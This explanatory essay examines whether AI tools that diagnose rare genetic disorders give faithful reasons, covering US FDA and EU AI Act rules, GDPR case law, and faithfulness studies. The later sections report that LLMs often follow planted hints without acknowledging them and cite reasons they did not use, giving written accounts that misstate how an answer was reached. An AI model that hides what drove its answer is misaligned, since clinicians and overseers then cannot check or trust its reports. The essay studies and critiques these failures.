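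Clinical geneticists want a named disorder because they use it to decide what to do next. If they suspect Noonan syndrome, they order sequencing of a group of genes that includes *PTPN11*. A microarray, which finds the 22q11.2 deletion, would usually miss the single-letter changes that cause Noonan syndrome. The child also needs a heart ultrasound, and clotting tests before any operation, because many people with the syndrome bleed easily.

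This is a good argument for naming a disorder, which the app has already done. It supports giving reasons only where they would change the next step. For example, the paediatrician may want to combine the app's answer with the heart murmur. If the app analysed only the face, the murmur makes the syndrome more likely. If the app also used the referral letter, the 89% may already account for the murmur, and adding it again would count it twice. Listing the information the app used would settle this, without any explanation of how it reached the diagnosis.

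Consumer organisations put more weight on accountability. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer federation BEUC argues that people who don't know why an algorithm decided against them cannot challenge the decision, and that the companies using the algorithm escape scrutiny. BEUC is concerned with decisions about credit, insurance, jobs and housing.

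A diagnosis differs from a loan refusal because a laboratory test can often show whether the diagnosis is right, and nobody can appeal against having a disorder. But families may want to contest decisions based on a diagnosis. If an insurer refused to pay for sequencing because the app had given Noonan syndrome only 4%, the parents would need to know what the 4% was based on. They would need the real basis, since rebutting a reason that played no part in the refusal would not help them.

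Developers and auditors can also use explanations to find out whether a model has learned a shortcut. If most of the app's training photographs of children with Noonan syndrome came from one clinic with a blue wall, the network might learn to recognise the wall. Saliency maps for a few hundred photographs could expose this if the maps are faithful, but testing the app on photographs from other clinics might expose it too. An auditor can do all this without the paediatrician seeing a map, so this argument supports giving auditors access to the model more than it supports showing reasons to clinicians.

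### The American exemption

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device unless an exemption applies. Congress created the relevant exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j*, software for clinicians is exempt if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
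2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the professional does not have to rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition is the closest thing in American law to a requirement for reasons, but it doesn't oblige anyone to give them. A developer who shows clinicians nothing can still sell the software as a device, subject to the FDA's rules, which may include clearance or approval before sale. In effect, Congress offered developers lighter regulation if they let clinicians check the software's recommendations. The government can withdraw the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm,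 and in deciding whether to do so, it must consider whether clinicians have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the advice.

The Noonan app fails the first condition. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, treats any picture that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical image, even if it was taken for another reason. A holiday snapshot would therefore count. One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that ranks possible diagnoses by the size, shape or appearance of an abnormality in an image.

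The app probably fails the third condition as well, because it returns one diagnosis instead of a ranked list, and the FDA does not regard a specific diagnostic output as a recommendation. The agency relaxed its position in 2026. Faruq and Deoras (2026), two FDA officials, explain in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the agency will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single answer when only one answer is clinically appropriate. But the software must meet all the other conditions, and a program that reads photographs cannot, so even a perfect list of facial features would not make the app exempt.

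Software that reads DNA data is in the same position. A sequencing machine detects fluorescent signals from tagged DNA, and software converts them into a sequence. The FDA classes this sequence as a pattern, along with any file that lists only where the patient differs from the reference sequence. A program that searches such a file for clinically important variants is therefore a device. But software that uses a laboratory's finished result can be exempt. In one of the FDA's examples, the software reads a patient's *BRCA1* status, family history and earlier mammogram results from the medical record and suggests extra breast screening.

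One possible rationale for the line is that clinicians can judge a reported finding for themselves but cannot do the same with pixels or thousands of raw variants. For the tools in the previous section, it has the following consequences:

| Tool | Input | Could it be exempt? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGestalt | Photograph of a face | No, because it analyses an image |
| Exomiser, or LIRICAL with DNA data | Variant file and HPO terms | No, because it analyses a sequence pattern |
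| LIRICAL without DNA data | HPO terms only | Yes, if clinicians can review the basis |
| RaDaR | Doctor's notes | Possibly, but clinicians would have to be able to review the basis of an LLM's answer |
| DeepRare with exome data | HPO terms and a variant file | No, because it analyses a sequence pattern |

The exemption thus gives LIRICAL's developers a reason to show its calculations, which they already do, but gives developers of a face classifier no reason to explain its reasoning, which is much harder to see.

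### What the FDA expects clinicians to see

If the developer rebuilt the Noonan app so that the paediatrician typed in the child's features instead of uploading a photograph, the app could meet the first condition, and the fourth would start to matter.

The FDA recommends telling clinicians who the software is for, what information it needs, how it works in general terms, what data the developers used, and how it performed in clinical studies. Nearly all of this would be the same for every patient. The agency also recommends telling clinicians some things about the individual case, including whether any inputs are missing or corrupted.

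Its examples show how much detail it calls for. One describes software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The labelling states the software's purpose, users and outputs, and clinicians have enough time and training to assess the evidence. The software is still a device because it does not make clear what information it takes from the patient's record or whether the developers tested it on independent data, and it gives clinicians no information about the "key variables that influenced the recommendations".

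On this reasoning, the rebuilt app would have to show which features it had used and which mattered most, such as the drooping eyelids and the heart murmur. It would probably not have to show every step from those features to Noonan syndrome. The FDA does add that clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, such as which guideline criteria the patient met. But it also warns against overloading clinicians, and advises developers to put the information that matters most to the decision first.

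These are recommendations, and a developer may satisfy the statute in another way. Some software cannot satisfy it, however clear its explanations are. The FDA considers that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, so a tool for choosing emergency treatment for a critically ill newborn would be a device. A version of the app that advised parents would also be a device, because the exemption covers only software for professionals.

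The statute doesn't mention faithfulness, but its wording seems to imply it. A feature that played no part in the app's answer is neither part of the "basis" for that answer nor a variable that "influenced" it. If the app used an LLM to write a convincing list of features after choosing the diagnosis, the developer would have trouble showing that the list met the condition. However, the FDA doesn't ask developers to show that the displayed reasons are the real ones. The one test it suggests specifically for this condition is usability testing, which would show whether clinicians understand the display but not whether it describes the software's reasoning correctly.

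### The European AI Act

European law treats the Noonan app differently. Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, an outside body must generally assess software that informs diagnostic decisions before it can be sold. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes AI devices that need such an assessment as high-risk and imposes duties on their developers that apply even if the device explains its reasoning.

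Two of these duties concern the clinician's understanding. Developers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The European Commission's page *Article 13* lists what the instructions should cover, including the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and risks. The second duty, described in the Commission's page *Article 14*, is to enable the people who oversee a system to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output too readily.

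Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 expressly requires the app to list features. A regulator might argue that nobody can interpret a disorder's name and a percentage alone. The developer could reply that the instructions explain what the 89% means, how often such results proved correct, and for which groups of children the app is less reliable. Article 13 requires developers to describe any ability the system has to explain its output, but only "where applicable", and Article 14 refers to the interpretation tools that are available. Neither phrase clearly obliges a developer to build an explanation into a system that lacks one.

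Neither article requires faithful reasons. The best legal argument for faithfulness would be indirect. If the app displayed a saliency map that highlighted the eyes when the network had responded to the wall, the map would stop clinicians from interpreting the output correctly. On that argument, a misleading explanation could breach the Act even if giving no explanation would not.

These duties do not apply to the app yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act to simplify it, postponed Articles 13 and 14 for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028.

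Systems already in use before the relevant date come under these rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that launched the Noonan app in 2027 and made no significant design changes might therefore never have to comply. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030, which could affect some public hospitals.

The duties could also change before they take effect. MedTech Europe (2026), the device industry's trade association, has long wanted AI requirements to be part of the device regulations, to avoid overlapping obligations. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports a separate December 2025 Commission proposal to move medical devices to the part of the Act where most of its requirements do not apply directly. The July 2026 amendments moved machinery there but not medical devices, though they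 let the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where the device regulations already give equivalent protection.

Until August 2028, the main European rules for the app are the device regulations. Manufacturers must provide clinical evidence that a device is safe and performs as intended, and they must tell users about its purpose, performance and remaining risks. They do not have to explain individual results.

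### A right to explanation that rarely reaches diagnosis

The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* entitles them to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. BEUC campaigned for this right.

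But the right applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, which do not include ordinary medical diagnosis. A lawyer could argue that the Noonan app is covered because Annex III includes systems that use biometric data to sort people by sensitive characteristics, and the app uses a child's face to infer a genetic disorder. It is debatable whether that category includes diagnostic software.

Even if the parents won that argument, they might not learn much about the network. Article 86 concerns the clinic's decision, and the clinic could explain that the app suggested Noonan syndrome, a geneticist examined the child, and sequencing then found a harmful variant in *PTPN11*. That explanation would describe the AI's role and the main elements of the decision without mentioning any facial feature the app used.

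The European Commission's page *Article 86* places the right in a chapter that the 2026 amendments did not delay, and *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a summary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, confirms that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 still stands. The right has therefore taken effect, but its scope is uncertain until December 2027, when the rules that define high-risk systems in Annex III start to apply.

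### Britain and the genetics profession

The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, where the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software. In 2022 the MHRA announced a reform programme that included Project Glass Box, on the interpretability of AI. In June 2024 it joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The regulators encourage developers to communicate a device's purpose, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. The principles are not binding, and the phrase "when available" allows for systems whose logic nobody can state. The developer of the Noonan app could follow them by publishing good performance data and acknowledging that the network cannot produce a medical explanation for its answers.

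Professional bodies in genetics have traditionally placed the duty to reason on people. The ACMG's 2015 scope of practice makes the geneticist responsible for the whole evaluation. Both it and the 2007 equivalent for counsellors, from the US National Society of Genetic Counselors (NSGC), predate the current tools. Writing "Noonan syndrome" in a child's record because an app gave it an unexplained score of 89% would fit poorly with the ACMG's description of the geneticist's job. But the geneticist could fix this by examining the child and ordering sequencing, whether or not the app gave reasons.

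Professional standards for laboratories come closer to regulating software. Under guidelines on diagnostic sequencing issued in 2016 on behalf of the European Society of Human Genetics (ESHG), laboratories should validate every part of their analysis software by testing it, and do so again after relevant changes. Standards for classifying variants require laboratories to weigh specified kinds of evidence, but they govern the laboratory's conclusion about a variant, not how an app infers a syndrome from a patient's face.

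### The procedure "actually applied"

The strongest legal demand for faithful reasons comes from a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract. An Austrian mobile operator turned a customer away because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit too poor. The customer asked how the assessment worked, relying on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

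The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case, C-203/22, in February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that people can understand which of their personal data it used and how, and can then challenge the decision. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

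If this ruling applied to the Noonan app, the clinic could not satisfy the parents with the network's source code, which would be accurate but useless to them. A polished paragraph about low-set ears would not be enough either, unless the network had responded to the ears. The Court suggested that it could help to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The clinic might report, to take an invented example, that the app's score falls from 89% to 52% when software raises the drooping eyelids in the photograph. Researchers test faithfulness in a similar way. Such a report would still not be a chain of reasoning, because it would not show why drooping eyelids point to Noonan syndrome rather than another disorder.

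However, the ruling will seldom apply to diagnosis. It concerns automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, according to *ECJ on scoring* (2025), a note on the case by the law firm Taylor Wessing. That article covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A paediatrician who examines the child, considers the app's suggestion and orders a test has made a human decision. But the Court held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. A clinic that referred every child who scored above 80% and turned the rest away would look much like the lenders in that case.

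AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the AI Act's right to explanation matters only where the GDPR does not already provide one. The parents would therefore look to the GDPR first, and their claim would be strongest where clinicians had used the least judgement. The American exemption, by contrast, requires a basis that clinicians can review so that they will use their own judgement. If the paediatrician did so, the parents would probably have no right under the GDPR ruling to learn how the app reached its 89%.

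## Are the stated reasons the ones that produced the diagnosis?

Anyone can check the reasons LIRICAL displays by repeating the multiplication. This isn't possible with an LLM or a face classifier, because its answer comes from a vast number of internal values that don't correspond to named features. Researchers therefore test whether its stated reasons are faithful by changing the input and seeing what happens to the answer.

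### Removing a reason and planting a hint

The infant in the earlier example has tetralogy of Fallot, a cleft palate and low calcium. An LLM diagnoses 22q11.2 deletion syndrome and cites all three findings. To test whether the model used the cleft palate, researchers can delete it from the notes and run the model again, a method called ablation. If the diagnosis changes, it probably depended on the cleft palate, but if it stays the same, the model may have cited a finding that it didn't use.

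In a hint test, testers add a suggested diagnosis to the model's input, such as "DiGeorge syndrome?" in the subject line of the referral letter, and compare the model's answers with and without it. If the hint changes the diagnosis but the written explanation never mentions it, the explanation has left out something that decided the outcome.

A removal test can expose stated reasons that didn't affect the model's diagnosis, and a hint test can expose influences that are missing from its explanation.

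Researchers can also alter the model's written reasoning while leaving the patient's notes unchanged. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) describes such a method for models that answer questions about medical images. An editing model changes one decisive detail in the reasoning, such as left to right or present to absent, so that the reasoning alone would lead to a different answer. If the original model's answer doesn't change to match, the written reasoning wasn't controlling it.

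### What happens when a cited finding disappears

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Each model chose an answer and listed up to five reasons, quoting the words in the question that supported each one. The researchers then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only 10% to 12% of the removals changed the answer, depending on the model.

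One question described a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. The correct answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder of the immune system. In the published example, the model's output listed three reasons, based on the infections, the boy's colouring and the blood cells. The researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections" but left in the next sentence, which mentioned several hospital stays for bacterial infections. The model could therefore have used the infections in both the original and the edited run.

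Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing reasons corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones. For ChatGPT, the rates were 31% and 5%. They take this as likely evidence that the models had often made up their reasons after choosing an answer. But ChatGPT initially got 92 of every 100 questions right, so removing a reason made about 4.6 right answers wrong and corrected only about 2.5 wrong ones. Accuracy fell from 92% to 90% for ChatGPT, from 89% to 84% for Gemini, and from 86% to 78% for Claude, so on average the models did slightly worse without the findings they had cited.

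In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test with 150 questions and six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Google's medical model MedGemma. They asked each model for its key clinical concepts, then removed the explicit mention of one concept at a time. Removing a concept changed the answer in 23.3% of cases, ranging from 19.2% for symptoms to 31.8% for anatomy.

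Bolla and colleagues conclude that clinicians should be especially cautious about explanations based on symptoms. That would matter in genetics, where the reasoning starts from the patient's features. But the comparison rests on about 160 concepts in each group, and the researchers acknowledge that their automatic sorting rules may have misclassified some. Symptoms are also hard to separate from anatomy. The researchers counted an infant's unusual facial features as symptoms and the same infant's heart defect as anatomy, although a geneticist would enter both as HPO terms.

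### A DiGeorge case, step by step

That infant is their worked example, and the diagnosis is a familiar one. A newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a malformation of the great vessels of the heart. Her mother was exposed to lithium during the pregnancy and has a history of alcohol use disorder. The question asks what further evaluation is most likely to find. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone, on the grounds that the infant had DiGeorge syndrome, and cited five concepts. Bolla and colleagues removed each in turn:

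| Concept cited by the model | Answer after removal | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features | Unchanged | Cited but unused |
| Cardiac anomalies | Changed to a sign of a blocked bowel | Genuinely causal |
| Maternal substance use | Unchanged | Cited but unused |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Genuinely causal |
| Hypoparathyroidism | Changed | Genuinely causal |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the explanation scored 0.60. Bolla and colleagues call the other two concepts rationalisations after the fact.

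The conclusion about the facial features is open to doubt. When the researchers removed the jaw and palate findings, the case description still included a heart defect that suggests the deletion, and low parathyroid hormone was still one of only five options. A geneticist who had counted the cleft palate as evidence might well have given the same answer without it.

The mother's history may instead have supported a rejected option. Lithium in early pregnancy raises the risk of a malformation of the tricuspid valve, and one of the other options described an abnormal tricuspid valve. A careful reasoner would consider the lithium but decide that the other findings outweighed it, so removing the lithium would not change the answer. It is unknown whether GPT-4o-mini reasoned this way, but the test would give the same result if it had.

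Two of the three concepts that passed, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are also puzzling because they are conclusions and the published version of the case mentions neither. It is therefore unclear what the researchers removed. Of the three concepts that do appear in the case, only the heart defect passed.

The answer could also have changed by chance. When the researchers reworded this question without removing anything, GPT-4o-mini chose a deletion on chromosome 5 instead in one of the three new versions. The same problem affects the overall results. OpenBioLLM, the least accurate of the six models, gave the same answer in only 73% of repeated runs of an unaltered question. If the removal test involved the same randomness, about a quarter of its answers would have changed with nothing removed, which is close to the 28% of its cited concepts that passed. Chance matters much less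 for MedGemma, which gave the same answer in 96% of runs and had 23% of its concepts pass.

### Why an unchanged answer doesn't prove that a reason went unused

Suppose a program multiplies likelihood ratios and displays every one, so its explanation is faithful by design. It is choosing between disorders A and B for a patient with three features. In this invented example, the features favour A over B by factors of 60, 20 and 10. The table shows the odds of A against B when the two disorders are equally common, and when B is 5,000 times as common as A.

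| Feature removed | A and B equally common | B 5,000 times as common |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12,000 to 1, so A | 2.4 to 1, so A |
| Factor of 60 | 200 to 1, so A | 1 to 25, so B |
| Factor of 20 | 600 to 1, so A | 1 to 8, so B |
| Factor of 10 | 1,200 to 1, so A | 1 to 4, so B |

In the middle column, removing any one feature leaves the answer unchanged, so the explanation scores 0 out of 3. It scores 3 out of 3 in the last column, where the answer changes whichever feature is removed. The program used all three features in the same way both times, so the difference in score shows only that the second decision was closer.

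Bolla and colleagues found that removing a cited concept changed the answer in 21.2% of cases when the model had been right and 39.8% when it had been wrong, which they call the correctness paradox. Faithful explanations could produce this pattern too, because models tend to be right when the evidence is overwhelming and wrong when the decision is close. Scores were also higher on hard questions than on easy ones, at 38% and 3.5% for MiniMax-M2.5.

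Bolla and colleagues suspect instead that the models recognise easy questions by a shortcut and then write a plausible justification. That would produce the same pattern, so the removal test cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The researchers acknowledge that removing a term may leave redundant clues in place. Afolabi and colleagues likewise call their figure of about 10% a lower bound, because removing one step at a time misses reasons that work together.

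Researchers could test this better by recording how far the probability of the diagnosis falls when they remove a finding, which would show the drop from 12,000 to 200 even though the answer stayed the same. They could also remove several findings together, or replace a finding with its opposite, for instance by listing the infant's calcium as normal. The most useful test would compare the effect of removing findings the model cited with the effect of removing findings it did not. If the answer changes just as often in both cases, the stated reasons are little evidence of what the model used. Neither study reports such a comparison.

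The results may also not carry over to genetics. Exam questions usually include several findings that point to one answer, and the model has only five options. A rare-disease tool chooses among thousands of disorders, many of them similar. In the ataxia case that LIRICAL's developers published, one feature, dysmetria, helped separate the first-ranked disease from the second. Removing one finding might therefore change a rare-disease tool's answer more often than an exam model's, whether or not its explanations were more faithful.

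### Following a hint without mentioning it

Redundant evidence cannot explain the results of hint tests, because the hint demonstrably changes the answer. In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each of their 100 questions stating that a wrong option was correct. They then searched each explanation for phrases such as "the hint suggests".

| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Mentioned using the hint |
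|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | Almost never |

Claude mentioned the hint more often than the other models did, but it chose the wrong option about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned the hint. When the hint was correct, Claude chose the hinted answer on all 100 questions and never mentioned the hint, even though the hint had changed its answer on 11 of them. The search could have missed subtle acknowledgements, so the true rates of mentioning the hint may be somewhat higher.

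The hint was blunt, and a model trained to follow instructions may have treated it as an instruction. The person who typed it would also know it was there. But a clinician who pastes in a 12-page record may not notice that a previous doctor wrote "DiGeorge syndrome?" on page 9, and would then depend on the explanation to reveal it.

Afolabi and colleagues also tried to influence the models by showing them three solved examples in which the correct answer was always option B, then asking a question with a different answer. The models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time, so there was no influence to report in their explanations. Earlier research had found models that were easily misled in this way, so results for one generation of models may not hold for the next.

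Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MedOmni-45°*, tried seven kinds of hint on seven models, using 1,804 medical questions. The hints included a suggestion from the user, a supposed clinical guideline, a highlighted option and a reference to the model's own earlier answer. They used another LLM to judge whether each explanation acknowledged the hint, and people checked a sample of its judgements. GPT-4o acknowledged the hint in roughly 20% to 30% of cases, while QwQ-32B, an open model trained to reason at length, did so in up to 84%. These percentages appear to cover only cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.

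GPT-4o was the most accurate model without hints, at 82.8%, but it was not the most open about its reasons. QwQ-32B was the least accurate, at 78.2%. How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the type of hint, and averaged less than 10% when the hint was built into structured information around the question. Electronic health records are full of structured information, including diagnostic codes that may reflect only an earlier doctor's suspicion.

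Ji and colleagues could not score OpenAI's o4-mini-high for faithfulness because it often gave no explicit reasoning. The commercial models in both hint studies date from 2025 or earlier. No comparable medical results appear to have been published for the leading models of late 2026, so it is uncertain whether their explanations mention hints more often.

### Can a chain be faithful if it leaves out the hint?

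LLM researchers disagree about what these tests show. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that written reasoning should never count as an explanation without further checks. They define a faithful explanation as one that identifies every important cause of the answer and correctly describes how those causes led to it.

Barez and colleagues cite cases in which a model's stated reasoning doesn't match how it reached its answer. In one case, researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined something like a remembered table of approximate sums with a separate calculation. When asked how it had reached the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Barez and colleagues expect such mismatches to persist because a model processes many things in parallel, while its written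 account can follow only one line at a time.

They also examined 1,000 recent papers on models that write out their reasoning. In 217 of them, the main claims depended on the reasoning being a true account of how the model worked. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests do not distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. Any short account of a complicated process leaves things out. They tested small open models on general-knowledge and science questions and found, as others had, that at least 80% of the explanations failed the hint test. They then examined the failures in three other ways.

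They first replaced the written reasoning with three dots. If the answer hadn't depended on the reasoning, it should have stayed the same. It changed more than 20% of the time in many of their settings, and 60% of the time in one.

They also ran each question repeatedly to see whether the model would mention the hint at least once. When the hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, one small model's chance of mentioning it rose to nearly 90% over 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in formatting or metadata, extra attempts made little difference for any of the three.

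The last method traces how the hint affects the answer. In the infant's case, a researcher would run the model on the letter with "DiGeorge syndrome?" in the subject line and save the reasoning, which never mentions that line. The researcher would then give the model the same letter without the subject line, but with the saved reasoning attached. If DiGeorge syndrome became more likely than it was with reasoning the model had produced without the subject line, some of the hint's influence must have passed through the saved text. Zaman and Srivastava found this effect in all three small models with the professor hint, and in several tests of two larger ones.

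Their results are good evidence that written reasoning often helps to produce the answer, but they are less reassuring for a clinician. In the example, the subject line shapes the reasoning, and through it the diagnosis, but the clinician sees only an argument about the heart, the palate and the calcium. The argument omits the subject line's influence, the one fact that would have led the clinician to discount the diagnosis. It doesn't help that the model would have mentioned the subject line in one of 16 attempts, because the clinician normally sees only one attempt.

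The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all written reasoning is faithful. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, and that models may need the reasoning to compute answers on hard tasks. Both want researchers to test written reasoning in several ways before relying on it.

Evidence from medical records suggests that written reasoning affects answers and can make them worse. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared 95 models on 87 tasks based on real clinical text. Of these models, 82 did worse when asked to reason step by step before answering. GPT-4o's average score fell by 8%, and weaker models tended to lose more. Requiring every tool to reason in writing before it answers could therefore reduce accuracy. DeepRare avoids this risk by writing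 its explanation only after it has ranked the disorders.

Barez and colleagues defend holding software to a higher standard than doctors, who also give reasons that are not the ones that moved them. They argue that people in critical jobs can be cross-examined against other evidence, and that developers can inspect a model's workings more directly than anyone can inspect a colleague's thinking. Software is also easier to test, because a hospital can give it the same case twice, with and without the cleft palate, whereas a geneticist will remember the first version.

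### Explanations of images

A tool that analyses photographs can explain its diagnosis in words or with a saliency map. Most of the evidence on verbal explanations comes from chest X-rays. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) altered either the image or the accompanying text given to six models, then scored how well each explanation identified what had influenced the answer. Commercial models scored 25.0% and open-source models 1.4%, although some open-source models answered just as accurately. The automatic scoring agreed with four radiologists about as well as the radiologists agreed with one another.

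Changes to the text affected the explanations more than changes to the image did. If the same is true of faces, a model given a child's photograph and a letter mentioning Noonan syndrome might describe drooping eyelids because of the letter. Moll and colleagues also found that an explanation could acknowledge a planted cue and still not be properly grounded in the evidence.

In an experiment reported in *CheXthought* (2026), researchers asked several models to interpret a chest X-ray step by step without supplying one. Every model described abnormal findings every time. A genetics clinic could run the same check by sending an app the referral letter without the photograph. If the app still describes the child's eyelids, the clinic will know that the app's descriptions of faces don't depend on having a photograph.

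Saliency maps need a different test, because they contain no statements to compare with the input. The usual method is to cover the highlighted area and see how far the score falls. Suppose an app gives a child a score of 89% for Noonan syndrome and its map highlights the eyes. If covering the eyes with a grey square lowers the score to 50%, while covering an equal area of cheek lowers it only to 86%, the eyes probably mattered to the score. If both lower it to 50%, the network may be reacting to the square itself, since no face in its training images had one.

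Redundant features can make this test misleading too. A face has two eyes, so covering one may not change the diagnosis even if the network relies on drooping eyelids. Editing the photograph to raise both eyelids would be a fairer test, provided the edit changes nothing else.

Another check is to replace the network's learned values with random ones and draw the map again. This erases what the network learned about syndromes, so the new map should look quite different. But some mapping methods respond mainly to edges in the picture and would outline the eyes, nose and mouth whether the values were learned or random. A clinician would find such a map convincing because geneticists examine those parts of the face.

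A map that passes these tests still shows only where the network was sensitive. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models. It describes methods that assign credit to parts of the input as mainly correlational, and says that a faithful explanation requires causal evidence. For a face, that evidence would come from changing one named feature at a time.

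### The missing test on rare-disease systems

No published study appears to have tested whether a rare-disease system's written reasons are faithful. The gap extends to clinical reasoning in general. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) reviewed methods for assessing such reasoning and rated faithfulness the weakest area. They found only one clinical study that removed stated reasons to see whether the answer changed, and it used multiple-choice questions.

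Some experiments on rare-disease tools come close to testing whether the stated reasons produced the diagnosis. *LA-MARRVEL* (2025) removed different kinds of information from the input to an LLM that ranks candidate genes. Removing the patient's phenotype harmed the ranking most, so the tool does use the phenotype. But the experiment removed all of the patient's features together, so it cannot show whether the features given in an explanation were the ones that mattered.

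In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), researchers tested how well two systems, one of them the LLM DeepSeek-V4-Pro, stayed accurate when a patient's record was incomplete. They deleted some of the HPO terms from 2,000 rare-disease cases, either at random or starting with the most distinctive, and ran both systems again. If they had also asked the LLM for its reasons, they could have checked whether deleting a feature it cited reduced accuracy more than deleting one it didn't.

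Such tests should also look for influences that an explanation leaves out. RareSeek-R1 works directly from the raw text of a patient's record, and Yang and colleagues asked whether such text holds useful signals that no HPO term captures. If the model uses such signals, an explanation that links only named features to a named disorder would omit them, even if every feature it listed had contributed to the diagnosis.

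A hospital could test a rare-disease system directly without access to its internal workings. It could take solved cases, add a wrong disorder to half of the referral letters, and count how often the diagnosis changed but the explanation didn't mention the letter. It could then replace each cited feature with a normal finding, do the same for uncited features, and repeat every run several times to measure how often the answer changes by chance.

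## How can a convincing chain lead to the wrong disorder?

A diagnosis can be wrong even when every stated reason helped to produce it. Zhao and colleagues studied how this happens in DeepRare, the system that searches for evidence, ranks disorders, then writes reasons for each. They randomly selected 200 cases in which DeepRare's top five suggestions did not include the correct diagnosis. Three specialists, each with a decade of experience in rare disease, independently sorted the cases by what had gone wrong.

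| What went wrong | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRare gave some features too much weight and others too little | 82 | 41% |
| It chose a look-alike disorder | 77 | 38.5% |
| It chose a different disease with a related mechanism | 31 | 15.5% |
| It made a factual error | 5 | 2.5% |
| It misused a source | 5 | 2.5% |

### Why the wrong chains read well

The specialists traced only 10 of the 200 failures to a factual error or a misused source. A clinician checking the other 190 explanations sentence by sentence might have found little to correct.

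One patient had hypophosphatasia, an inherited disease in which low activity of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase weakens the bones. The input to DeepRare included osteoporosis, wedge-shaped vertebrae, joint and muscle pain, and low alkaline phosphatase. It also included a positive test for antinuclear antibodies, which are common in autoimmune disease but also occur in many healthy people. DeepRare's top-ranked diagnosis was Sjögren syndrome, an autoimmune disease that mainly affects the tear and saliva glands. Its reasons were that the pain fits Sjögren syndrome and the antibodies suggest autoimmunity.

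Both reasons are true, but the specialists regarded low alkaline phosphatase in someone with severe bone disease as decisive evidence of hypophosphatasia. DeepRare did mention the low enzyme level under its third suggestion, Whipple disease, but as a nonspecific sign of chronic illness.

Prose makes this kind of error hard to see. Suppose the antibodies multiply the odds of Sjögren syndrome by 4, and the low enzyme multiplies the odds of hypophosphatasia by 100 (both numbers are invented). In a display like LIRICAL's, the enzyme's bar would be much longer than the antibodies' bar. In a written explanation, "the antibodies support an autoimmune cause" looks just as strong as "the low enzyme supports a bone disease".

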